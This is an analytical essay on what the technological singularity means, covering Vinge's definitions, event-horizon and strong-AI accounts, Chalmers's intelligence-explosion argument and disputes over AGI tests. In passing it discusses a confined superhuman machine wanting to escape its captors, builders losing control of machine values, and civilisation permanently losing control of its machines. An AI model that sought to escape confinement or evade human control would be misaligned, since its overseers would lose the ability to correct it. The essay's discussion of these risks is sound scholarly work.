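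This argument assumes that the confined machine wants to escape, and Good's docile machine might not. Vinge's other argument covers machines with rules of obedience built into their minds. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would also make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition between firms or armies would favour the dangerous machines. He offered no evidence for this loss of ability, but the argument depends on it, because competition would not favour the dangerous machines if obedient ones were just as capable.

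Vinge also complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of the runaway. That is a fair criticism of the paper he was quoting, but Good had raised the possibility of human extermination in a 1959 lecture. Vinge remembered a "Meta-Golden Rule" of Good's, which he paraphrased as a command to treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He could not find where Good had published it and asked readers for help.

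Vinge's disagreement with von Neumann shows that he did not consider unpredictability alone sufficient for a singularity. In 1993 he wrote only that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. In the Locus interview he went further, and took von Neumann to have meant that technology would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable. This is a generous reading of Ulam's sentence, which does not mention what anyone can know. Vinge agreed that such a situation would be much like the one he had in mind, but he insisted that it was "not quite the same thing", because for him the fundamental reason for the singularity was that technology creates something smarter than humans.

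### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge's argument about the captors relies only on speed, which he described in the 1993 paper as the lesser kind of superiority. He called a mind that thinks like a human, only faster, weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would be "more than cranking up the clock speed", though he admitted that it was hard to say what the difference would be. He gave the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed. A thousand years of a dog's life would probably not add up to a single human insight, but the outcome might be different if the mind were rewired first.

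The distinction matters for the claim that people cannot know what comes after the singularity. If experiments took no time, a weakly superhuman physicist who thought a thousand times as fast as a human one would do a century's work in about five weeks. Nobody can say today what she would find, but that is the ordinary uncertainty about the next hundred years of physics, arriving sooner. Nobody in 1900 could have described the physics of 2000 either. A human physicist could have taken every step in her reasoning, so human physicists could read her papers afterwards and learn from them, as students learn in a term what took earlier generations decades to discover.

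A human reader might be unable to understand a strongly superhuman physicist's papers, and more time would not help, just as it would not give a dog human insight. The claim that the world after the singularity is unknowable to people living before it, and not just hard to forecast, depends on minds of this kind. Vinge believed that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak model, and that the strong model was a better guide to the world after the singularity.

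Vinge also guessed at what strongly superhuman beings would be like. They would exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. Describing these beings is in some tension with calling them unknowable, and Vinge was aware of this. He wrote in 1998 that he liked to speculate about the post-human world, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so.

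Vinge's definition did not require strong superhumanity. In the 1998 discussion, he wrote that the most conservative form of uploads, which are copies of human minds running on computers, would be only weakly superhuman, since running faster would not make them much greater within themselves. To the outside world, though, a form of superhumanity would exist. A society of fast uploads therefore seems to meet the condition he set in 1993 but lack the feature that would make it incomprehensible, so his definition includes cases that his claim about unknowability does not cover.

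### Did the definition change?

When Blaschke asked him in 2003 whether his conception of the singularity had changed, Vinge said that it had not changed substantially and that only the weight he gave to different technologies had shifted. His descriptions of the central event support this. In 1983 he referred to "intelligences greater than our own", and in the 2003 interview he described beings smarter than humans in every way that we think of humans as smart and creative.

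Vinge was less consistent about what can be known beyond the singularity. He told Kelly in 1995 that things beyond it are "completely unknowable", and that this was the reason for the name. In 1998 he agreed that a "prediction horizon" was part of what he had wanted the word to convey. The event itself is the arrival of superhuman minds, but unknowability explains why he called it a singularity, so it has a larger part in his thinking than the 1993 paper alone would suggest.

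Vinge noticed that most of the objections he met in 1998 were to this claim, not to the possibility of machine intelligence, and he partly retreated from it. He still thought it very credible that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind and less knowable. His intuition also supported the stronger version, but he had no decisive argument for it, and over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. In that picture, the conscious part of a superhuman being might be no deeper than a human's but might draw on immense unconscious processing, so that from outside the being would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson wrote during the discussion that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, though for some reason Vinge still liked to use the word.

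Vinge's later descriptions of the world after the singularity varied in strength. He called it "intrinsically unknowable" in 2003 but only "less knowable/predictable than before" in a 2005 talk, and in 2007 he said it was as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. He tended to use strong wording when introducing the idea to a general audience, and milder wording when answering critics or explaining his terms.

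Vinge explained the term "singularity" most fully in a 2005 talk. He compared the event to singularities in mathematics, where some regularity is lost but nothing need become infinite, and in physics, where the rules change profoundly (Vinge, 2005). He had already conceded in 1998 that the label's greatest weakness was its suggestion that something goes to infinity, which he had never meant. Arguments that growth cannot become infinite by a definite date therefore do not count against his claim.

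In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for a lecture series on long-term thinking, Vinge (2007) restated the definition "just for the record". He thought it plausible that people would, in the fairly near future, use technology to create, or become, creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. He called this event the "Technological Singularity" and described what comes after it as unimaginable. He then joked that this made long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition", which shows how closely he linked the event to the unimaginability of what follows.

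The rest of the talk describes futures without a singularity, which give an independent check on what Vinge meant by the word. He thought the most likely reason for a singularity not to happen was that nobody would ever learn to write the software. Large projects would fail one after another, customers would stop wanting faster chips that they could not use, and Moore's law would end without reaching a physical limit. In 1998 and 2005 he had suggested a rule that would produce this outcome, in which software effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. This is much like the diminishing returns that critics of Good's argument expect. He did not claim that the rule was true, and he pointed out that it did not specify how to measure software effectiveness.

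The futures that follow such a failure are unpredictable. They include a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, a long golden age, and a cycle in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. Vinge remarked that "Who knows?" had become a catchphrase of the talk, and that he had often applied it to the most serious issues. He could not say how long a recovery would take, or whether a full one was possible. He still counted all of these as futures without a singularity, because superhuman minds do not arrive in them.

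One remark in the talk complicates this reading. Vinge thought it reasonable that, even without the singularity, the human species would become "something greater" at the far end of the golden age, 20,000 or 50,000 years from now. Becoming superhuman therefore seems not to be enough for a singularity either. He did not explain the exception. The talk's opening definition mentions technology and the fairly near future, and perhaps he considered one or both part of the meaning. In that case, a species that outgrew itself over hundreds of centuries would not have gone through a singularity.

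Vinge expected people to notice the singularity. In a later interview, *time will tell*, Marshall suggested to him that it could have happened last Tuesday without our knowing, just as ants have never noticed us. Vinge found the thought intriguing but expected the singularity to be strikingly evident, even if humans did turn out to be like ants. Someone whose intelligence had been amplified might wake up with a proof of the Riemann conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and find it as obvious as balancing a cheque book had been a few weeks before. In this respect his singularity differs from an event horizon, which a traveller may cross without feeling anything. He added that if claims of an invisible singularity ever became common, they would probably come from enthusiasts defending themselves because no singularity had arrived.

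## Does superhuman intelligence make the future unpredictable?

Vinge mostly treated the unknowable future as a consequence of superhuman minds. Other writers made it the definition of the singularity, known as the event-horizon account. Defenders of that definition have to show that there would be a point past which humans cannot model the future, and they usually argue that nobody can predict a mind more intelligent than their own.

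### Who called it an event horizon?

On 16 September 1998, Michael Lorrey wrote about a "singularity event horizon" on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, though others may have used the phrase before him. His message was part of a two-week open discussion of Vinge's concept (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Lorrey thought that every observer has a horizon, which recedes as the observer becomes more intelligent, so nobody ever reaches the singularity.

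Three days later, Vinge agreed that a person who became more than human would see the singularity "more properly as a horizon", but he still preferred the word "singularity". To him, "horizon" suggested the technological changes of the past, which human minds had been flexible enough to absorb. It also suggested that the same person would exist on both sides. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child, and thought it odd to say that the embryo had passed a horizon.

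The label stuck after Yudkowsky (2007) named an "Event Horizon" school of thought, listed Vinge as its only advocate and called it the original meaning of "singularity". The *FAI FAQ draft*, an introductory text posted online for comment, then attributed the phrase, in quotation marks, to Vinge's 1993 paper. A reader replied that the paper mentions neither event horizons nor black holes. In *Hear that?*, Dvorsky (2011) described the singularity as a "social event horizon" without mentioning Vinge. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "we are past the event horizon", as Fortune (2025) reported.

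The attribution to Vinge is therefore only partly right. He partly meant a prediction horizon, but he declined to use the word "horizon" when others suggested it.

### The weak form and the strong form

The weak form of the argument says that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so once more capable minds produce it, the future will be fundamentally different from the present. This is plausible, but such a future may still be partly predictable. A European in 1800 who knew that populations were growing could have expected larger cities in 2000, even if life in them would have astonished her.

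Yudkowsky states the strong form as the claim that you must be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Humans are less intelligent than that, and such minds would shape everything that happened after they arrived, so the future would be "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky illustrates the first step with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He writes that you must play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move.

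### What a weaker chess player can predict

The claim about Deep Blue's moves is nearly right. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play those moves himself, and would then play as well as Deep Blue. A weaker player therefore cannot predict all its moves, though he can predict some, since even a beginner can name the move when only one is legal. He could also run a copy of the program, but then the predictions would come from the copy, which plays at Deep Blue's level.

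The same weak player can predict with great confidence that Deep Blue will beat him. In the Elo system, a player rated D points higher than the opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Deep Blue had no official rating, but if it played at about 2,700, the figure in Yudkowsky's comparison of chess programs, it could expect 0.91 points per game against a player rated 2,300, 0.99 against one rated 1,900 and 0.999 against one rated 1,500. The weakest of these players can be surest of the result, although he probably understands Deep Blue's moves least.

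The strong form is mistaken because being unable to predict every action does not make humans unable to predict anything. As a mind becomes more intelligent, its success can become easier to predict even as its methods become harder to foresee. Its success is easier to predict only when it is far more capable than its opponent, however. Before the 1997 match, an amateur could have been much surer of losing to Deep Blue than of Deep Blue beating the world champion. If two superhuman systems of similar ability were in conflict, people might understand both systems' goals and still have no idea which would win.

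Chess is also an unusually easy case, because everyone knows Deep Blue's goal. In a variant called losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. Someone who did not know which game the computer was playing could predict that each piece would move according to the rules, but not whether the computer would end up with most of the pieces or none.

### Predicting from goals and from limits

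Several of the people Hanson invited to comment on Vinge's idea in 1998 used one of these other routes to a prediction. Bostrom argued from goals, reasoning that people will create or become the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values. It would then use its advanced technology to make the world conform to those values. To forecast the result, one would ask who is likely to build it and what they want. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, meaning that the future contains a fairly small number of tracks, each ending in a world with as much as possible of whatever some value favours.

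Bostrom saw that this would leave a lot unknown. Even if we knew that a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure, we might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter would do so, or imagine what living in that world would be like. The hypothesis also assumes that the builders give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake, and he saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches. His forecast therefore depends on the builders' control over the machine, which Vinge had given reasons to doubt in 1993.

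Even if we don't know the machine's goals, we can make some predictions from limits on what any mind can do. The physicist Michael Nielsen gave several examples in the same exchange. Special relativity, with some further evidence, makes it very likely that no machine will ever send a signal faster than light. In 1982 two groups of physicists found that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proof used only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s, so they discovered a limit on all future technology by reasoning from an existing theory.

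Vinge accepted that Nielsen's examples were clear goals that even superhuman minds could not attain. But these limits only exclude possibilities and leave open nearly everything people care about. No one can infer from the light-speed limit on signals whether human beings will still exist in 2200. Nielsen admitted that such limits were arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would develop.

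Economic reasoning might fill part of this gap. Bostrom suggested that if several independent superhuman agents competed, some of their behaviour would follow from economic rationality. An agent that wasted its resources would tend to lose them to one that did not, whatever their goals. He also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. One reason to expect this is that matter and energy are useful for almost any goal.

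These predictions are less secure than Nielsen's. Bostrom himself suspected that there might be only one superhuman agent, in which case competition would not constrain it. A machine with a modest goal might never leave the solar system. Vinge speculated that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. Someone who does not know a machine's goals can therefore predict with some confidence what it cannot do, and with less confidence what it would find useful, but not what it will eventually bring about.

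### Goldfish, insects and people

Defenders of the strong form can reply that even a bad chess player understands what winning is, whereas people might be unable to grasp what a superhuman mind was trying to achieve, however patiently it explained. Vinge compared humans facing such minds to goldfish facing humans.

Hanson objected that this comparison puts all creatures on a single scale and assumes that each is incomprehensible to those far below it. He thought the important difference was between minds that can form abstract ideas and minds that cannot. Goldfish don't understand people because they seem to have no abstract understanding of anything. Humans have abstract understanding and several sciences of mind, and groups of people already understand things that none of their members could understand alone. Hanson therefore expected the future to get gradually harder to predict the further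 ahead we look, as it always has, rather than to become unpredictable beyond a certain point, as Vinge thought.

Damien Sullivan gave a more mathematical version of the objection. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation that a computer can. He concluded that a human and a superhuman mind would differ the way two computers with different amounts of memory do, not the way a computer differs from a wristwatch.

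This shows at most that people could follow superhuman reasoning in principle. If a machine's reasons for a decision ran to ten billion steps, a person checking one every second without sleeping would need about 317 years. If the machine acted the next day, people could not in practice have predicted its decision, even though they could understand each step. Hanson's objection is stronger than Sullivan's here because Hanson claimed only that people could understand the general nature of such a mind, which may not require following every step.

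Vinge's only answer to Hanson's objection was his intuition. That intuition may be right, but it cannot support a claim as strong as absolute unpredictability.

In the first of the open-discussion posts by Finney and colleagues, Hal Finney argued that insects predict humans fairly well at the level of detail that concerns them. Butterflies avoid large animals, which works because people do sometimes try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches live successfully alongside us without understanding anything about us. Likewise, we might predict some simple things about superhuman minds while knowing nothing of their inner lives.

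Finney's example shows partial predictability, which is enough to refute the strong form but might not help anyone survive. Insects owe their success to millions of years of evolution among large animals, whereas no human has lived among superhuman minds. Even with that long history, insects were not prepared for pesticides, and their model of the world, which had been accurate until then, failed completely.

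Hanson had hoped that a specific concept would hold everyone's attention in the discussion. He complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", which is close to the weak form.

### Unpredictability as a definition

Even if the argument succeeded, unpredictability would be an awkward way to define an event, because it depends on who is predicting. Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's contributors, wrote in 1998 that the singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had no working model of the technological society around them and faster change would leave them about as confused as before. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon implies an observer and has no fixed position.

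Sullivan went further in the open discussion. He thought superhuman achievement had begun long ago, because companies and markets already design things that no single person can understand, such as a Boeing 747. If the singularity is the point at which a science-fiction writer can no longer imagine stories, he added, an economist might notice "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP" when it occurs.

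How far ahead people can predict also depends on when they make the prediction. Nobody in 1900 could have foreseen the internet, but by 1995 people could say a good deal about its next few years. A definition based on unpredictability therefore gives the singularity no date unless it specifies when the prediction is made.

Predictability also comes in degrees. Nielsen pointed out that predicting an event requires only a reason to think some outcomes more likely than others, not certainty. Suppose a forecaster's model of the world has a fixed chance of remaining valid through each year. The table shows how long it takes for the chance that the model is still valid to fall to 50% and to 10%.

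| Chance of surviving each year | Years until 50% | Years until 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 229 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 22 |
| 50% | 1 | 3.3 |

The forecaster can predict much less far ahead in the last row than in the first, but there is no row at which the future becomes unpredictable. Placing a horizon requires choosing a threshold, and in the first row the choice between 50% and 10% moves the horizon by 160 years.

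Causes other than superhuman intelligence can make the future just as hard to predict. A nuclear war would ruin most forecasts, and the futures without a singularity that Vinge described in 2007 were also hard to predict. A superintelligence might even make the future more predictable. If it had no rivals and a stable, known goal, it could end the wars, elections and accidents that make human affairs difficult to forecast, and the world would settle onto one of Bostrom's tracks.

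Bostrom raised a version of this case in 1998, in which superintelligence arrives and technology then advances at a nearly vertical rate, but people can still predict the results. He asked whether this would mean that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. He called the question purely verbal, but thought it worth settling so that people would not talk past one another. On a strict reading of the event-horizon account, there would have been no singularity, which is an odd thing to say about a world that superhuman minds had transformed within a few years.

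In July 2026 Bostrom told Business Insider that it may be impossible to know exactly when we have crossed into the singularity, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. He compared the crossing to a traveller falling into a black hole. At some point she will "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, yet to her "everything still seems the same as before".

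The physics of the comparison is sound, but a traveller who crosses the horizon loses only the chance of going back. She can still predict her next few minutes. Bostrom's image therefore suits a point of no return better than a limit on prediction, and a civilisation could pass either without passing the other. For example, it might permanently lose control of its machines while their behaviour remained easy to forecast.

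People could also fail to notice a limit on prediction because daily life depends mostly on short-term forecasts. Forecasts for next month might remain accurate after forecasts for the next twenty years had become worthless. People would discover the change only when their long-term forecasts failed, and some of those fail even in ordinary times. Vinge saw little value in the idea of a singularity that nobody could detect. When he listed the possible futures for the open discussion, he put one that is "not recognizable" in the same category as no singularity at all.

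### Planning for a future that one cannot see

The best argument for the event-horizon account is that it explains the choice of the word "singularity". The intelligence explosion and strong AI already have their own names. Vinge said in 1998 that he liked the term "singularity" because it suggests a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to replace it.

The same failure matters to anyone who has to plan. Pension funds and governments use models based on a world in which humans make all the discoveries and decisions. The weak form of the argument is a reason to trust these models less once machines make some of them, and to settle beforehand anything that would be hard to change later, such as the values built into the machines.

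The strong form would make such preparation pointless. Bostrom observed that if nothing about the world after the singularity could be known, nobody would have a reason to try to bring it about in a desirable way, because they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. Hanson thought the word "unknowable" had already stopped many capable people from thinking past a certain date, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to shut down analysis.

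Vinge replied that in a soft takeoff, speculating about what superhuman minds might be like would be "a matter of life and death". He compared several possible futures and looked for early symptoms of each. One symptom of an approaching singularity would be lasting technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving between sectors. Another would be that the most effective research organisations were no longer short of scientists and engineers.

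He also suggested watching how people build large software systems. If they turned from conventional engineering to unpredictable, biological methods, he would expect a singularity. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in biological terms. This was a good guess, since the leading AI systems of the following decades were neural networks, which engineers train instead of programming line by line. But the event-horizon account allows this prediction, because it concerns the approach to the singularity.

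Vinge's most useful forecast was that a hard takeoff during an arms race would be one of the few really deadly developments. If two states each believed that the first to achieve superintelligence would win for good, they might spy on each other with ever better technology and take very big chances in the final hours of the race. A government can act on this warning without knowing what the machines would do afterwards, as long as it recognises beforehand that both sides would have a strong incentive to take those chances.

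## Does the singularity begin when strong AI is created?

A definition that depends on what people can predict gives the singularity no agreed date. The strong-AI account avoids this problem by dating the singularity from the creation of the first strong AI, regardless of what people predicted or what happens afterward.

The futurist David Wood uses the strong-AI account in the first line of Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter of his book *The Singularity Principles*. He describes the singularity there as "the anticipated creation of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)".

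### Human level or above it?

A few sentences later, Wood gives a fuller definition with four elements:

1. The singularity is an unprecedented and radical break in human history.
2. The emergence of AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans" triggers it.
3. Once it starts, the change takes at most about a decade.
4. Its outcomes are practically impossible to foresee.

Wood considers all four elements important, so the fuller definition requires much more than the opening line. A machine that equalled people at every intellectual task but surpassed them at none would be AGI, yet it would not satisfy the second element. A machine that surpassed them might still not satisfy the third if the world took forty years to change.

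Wood also describes four rival usages. Singularity University, an organisation that runs courses on fast-moving technologies, uses the word for the disruption that follows when a new technology, such as digital photography, overtakes an old one. Kurzweil uses it for a transformation of every part of human life. The third usage refers to humans losing their place as the most intelligent species, and the fourth is Vinge's. The singularity does not begin when a machine matches human intelligence under any of these definitions. To illustrate the third, Wood quotes Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. In this forecast, the takeover comes after machines reach human level.

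Other definitions also leave it unclear whether the singularity begins when strong AI is created. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) sometimes defines it as the events likely to occur "right at or shortly after the birth of strong artificial intelligence". Strong AI may be the singularity if these events occur right at its birth, but is only the cause if they occur shortly after. The New Yorker, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, wrote in 2011 of the moment when AI becomes "as strong as, if not stronger than, human kind". The dictionary's own definition refers to the point at which AGI "outpaces" human intelligence, so AGI could exist for some time before the singularity.

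Some writers clearly choose the higher level. Danaylov reports that Michael Anissimov defined the singularity as transhuman intelligence. He also cites John Smart, who expects technological change to become autonomous, surpass humans in mental complexity or improve itself almost instantly. Smart expects that once one of these happens, the others will soon follow. Vinge belongs in this group because he treated human-level AI as the last step before the singularity.

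Writers who say the singularity begins with human-level AI mostly do so in passing. Wood sets a higher threshold within a few lines, and Danaylov puts his human-level definition in brackets after saying he prefers one based on Vinge and Good. The human-level definition is still worth examining separately because it is the only one under which creating strong AI is enough for a singularity.

### Two meanings of "strong AI"

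Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) introduced the term "strong AI" for the thesis that a computer running the right program literally has a mind and understands things. In weak AI, the computer is only a tool for studying the mind.

Searle rejected the strong thesis. His best-known argument describes a person who cannot read Chinese but answers written questions in it by following a rule book. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet the person understands none of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the claims behind the story as that brains cause minds and that rules for arranging symbols are not enough to give the symbols meaning.

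The later sense of "strong AI" concerns only what a machine can do. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), in 2023 Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions and case studies of AGI, including Searle's. They still judged AGI by its capabilities, regardless of the processes that produce them.

The two senses of strong AI could give the singularity very different dates. Searle's sense is a thesis, so it gives a date only if we ask when the first machine with a mind will exist. If he is right, nobody will create one just by designing programs, because the machine would also need the causal powers of a brain. Programs might then outperform every human for a century without strong AI in his sense arriving. If he is wrong, it might arrive early, because a program that understood only as much as a three-year-old would have a mind, even though it would be nowhere near matching adults across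 all intellectual tasks.

Ability is the relevant sense of "strong AI" for a claim about what machines will do to the world. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, stipulates that intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave. He argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

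A program can design a faster chip without understanding it. This weakens Vinge's 1993 remark, which listed Searle's argument among the reasons the runaway might never start. Wood makes a similar distinction when he rejects the popular idea that the singularity comes when an AI "becomes self-aware". Self-awareness might mean that the system can inspect and improve its own code, or that it has conscious feelings. The first could speed up progress in AI even without the second.

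### Why human-level AI might lead to more

The strong-AI account is attractive mainly because many people expect much more capable machines to follow soon after the first human-level one. Chalmers turned this expectation into an explicit argument, using three terms:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

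The argument then runs as follows:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualifies every line of his argument with "absent defeaters". He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In a comment on the IEET website, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused during a talk to define AI, AI+ and AI++. The published paper defines them, but its definitions still rank all minds on one scale.

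For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so intelligent designers should be able to do the same much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, and that anyone who wonders about the matter must live on one of them. Its appearance here therefore doesn't show that it is easy to produce. In his response to critics, *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers accepted that the evolutionary argument should have only a secondary role.

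The second premise connects strong AI to more intelligent systems. Chalmers supports it with the idea of an extendible method, a method that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If such a method produces the first AI, improving the method soon produces AI+.

Some methods are not extendible. Sexual reproduction reliably creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Emulations might still help create greater intelligence, for example if researchers run them on faster hardware or learn how to modify them. Chalmers thinks programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are likely to be extendible, since engineers can usually improve a program or learning algorithm after it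 first works.

Opponents of the second premise might say that humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence, or that people can build minds as good as their own but none better. Chalmers finds it implausible that either limit would fall exactly at the human level. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers replied that the premise needs only a small, finite extension, enough to take a machine from the level of an average person past that of the best person. This answers McDermott's objection, but it doesn't show that the extension will be easy. If the necessary improvement took fifty years to find, AI+ would not follow "soon after" in Chalmers's sense.

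The third premise rests on Good's reasoning and on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only long enough to reach superintelligence. If that required a hundredfold increase on some suitable scale, and each generation were 10% better than the last, 49 generations would be enough.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences applied the same reasoning to teaching. If people trained a superteacher who surpassed all existing teachers at every teaching activity, the superteacher would also be better at training teachers. The superteacher could then train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. AI design may differ in both respects, but a defender of the third premise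 has to argue that it does.

A defeater, in Chalmers's terminology, is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war or a ban on AI research would be a defeater. An AI+ might also decline to build a successor because it judged that a successor would not serve its interests. Diminishing returns are not defeaters, because they remove the capacity and so make a premise false. If anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater, the argument would amount only to the claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

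Chalmers thought a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention, was the most likely obstacle. When he discussed prevention at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would probably not try it, because a foreign power might then create AI first.

### Strong AI without an explosion

Each conditional premise could fail after strong AI had arrived. If a machine reached the level of an average person and nobody could improve it much, the singularity would have happened according to the strong-AI account, even though nothing would be more intelligent than existing people. If such a machine were also uneconomical, as Good expected, few employers would use it.

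Suppose the second premise holds but the third fails because of diminishing returns. There may well be AI+ in that case, but not AI++. Chalmers would not call this a singularity, since he reserves the word for Good's intelligence explosion and writes in his reply that greater-than-human intelligence alone "falls short" of one.

Even if all the premises are true, the singularity need not closely follow the creation of strong AI. Chalmers allows decades for each of the last two steps, so superintelligence could arrive a generation or more after strong AI. Kurzweil also gives human-level AI and the singularity separate dates.

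An intelligence explosion could even begin before strong AI exists. Chalmers points out that recursive self-improvement need not start at the human level. A system with much less overall intelligence than a person might still be able to improve itself or design a better successor. If the process continued, it would eventually reach AI, AI+ and AI++, passing through strong AI along the way. In 2010 he did not think it obvious that such systems could exist. But the possibility shows that strong AI is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for an intelligence explosion to start.

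### What tests could show

The strong-AI account is easier to test than its rivals. In principle, researchers could examine a machine on the day of its release and find out whether it matches humans. They would not have to wait for years of accelerating growth, as they would to confirm an intelligence explosion, or decide whose forecasts had failed. The definition also does not depend on whether the outcome is good or bad, so an optimist and a pessimist could agree that the singularity had begun.

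This advantage depends on having a test that people accept. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that no generally accepted empirical test exists. Proposed tests include holding a human-like conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, passing as a student and doing ordinary jobs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

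It is also unclear which humans the machine has to match. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ in ability, education and access to tools, and nobody has fixed a standard set of tasks. Chalmers uses the average human. In 2025, a group led by Dan Hendrycks chose a well-educated adult, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). These standards can be made precise, but under the strong-AI account each gives a different date for the start of the singularity.

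The account also leaves out the mechanism and the consequence. A laboratory could build strong AI and keep it secret, and on this definition the singularity would have begun without affecting anyone outside. Surveys suggest that experts expect a long delay between ability and use. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a large survey of AI researchers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The respondents treated the two as separate events, although the 69-year gap is only a rough guide because the wording of the questions affected the answers.

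### Machines with uneven abilities

Testing for strong AI is difficult because machines don't acquire all human abilities at the same time. Pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades. In their psychometric study, Hendrycks's group found that the AI systems they examined had a "jagged" profile, strong on tasks that depended on knowledge and very weak at storing long-term memories.

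When a machine's abilities are uneven, the date of strong AI depends on how one combines the scores for each ability. The table gives invented scores for one line of machines, where 100 is the level of an average adult.

| Ability | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 110 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Programming | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| Writing | 70 | 90 | 120 | 150 |
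| Learning on the job | 20 | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Long-term memory | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Average | 58 | 102 | 190 | 360 |

Strong AI arrives in year 2 if the average has to reach 100, in year 4 if most of the abilities do, and in year 6 if all of them do. The average is the least trustworthy test, because an excellent mathematics score offsets a memory that barely works. Requiring every ability to reach 100 is closest to the usual meaning of "general", but by then the machine's mathematics score is eight times the human level. Under that rule, there may never be a machine that is simply as intelligent as a person, because the first strong AI would already be superhuman in most respects.

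Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig claimed in a 2023 essay that AGI already existed. Musser (2026) explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but not very good. He thinks AGI arrived with those models because learning to predict text enabled them to attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

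This definition gives an early and fairly clear date by dropping the comparison with human ability. A machine could be general in his sense and still be worse than a child at everything it attempted, so its creation would be a poor starting point for the singularity.

The dispute intensified after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. OpenAI made no official declaration, and Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, read Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" as a claim about a historical period. An era can begin without any machine passing a test on a particular day, so his remark doesn't give the date that the strong-AI account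 needs.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how hard it is to measure even one ability. In this benchmark, systems have to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. These results are impressive, and sceptics had asked for this kind of novel task, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

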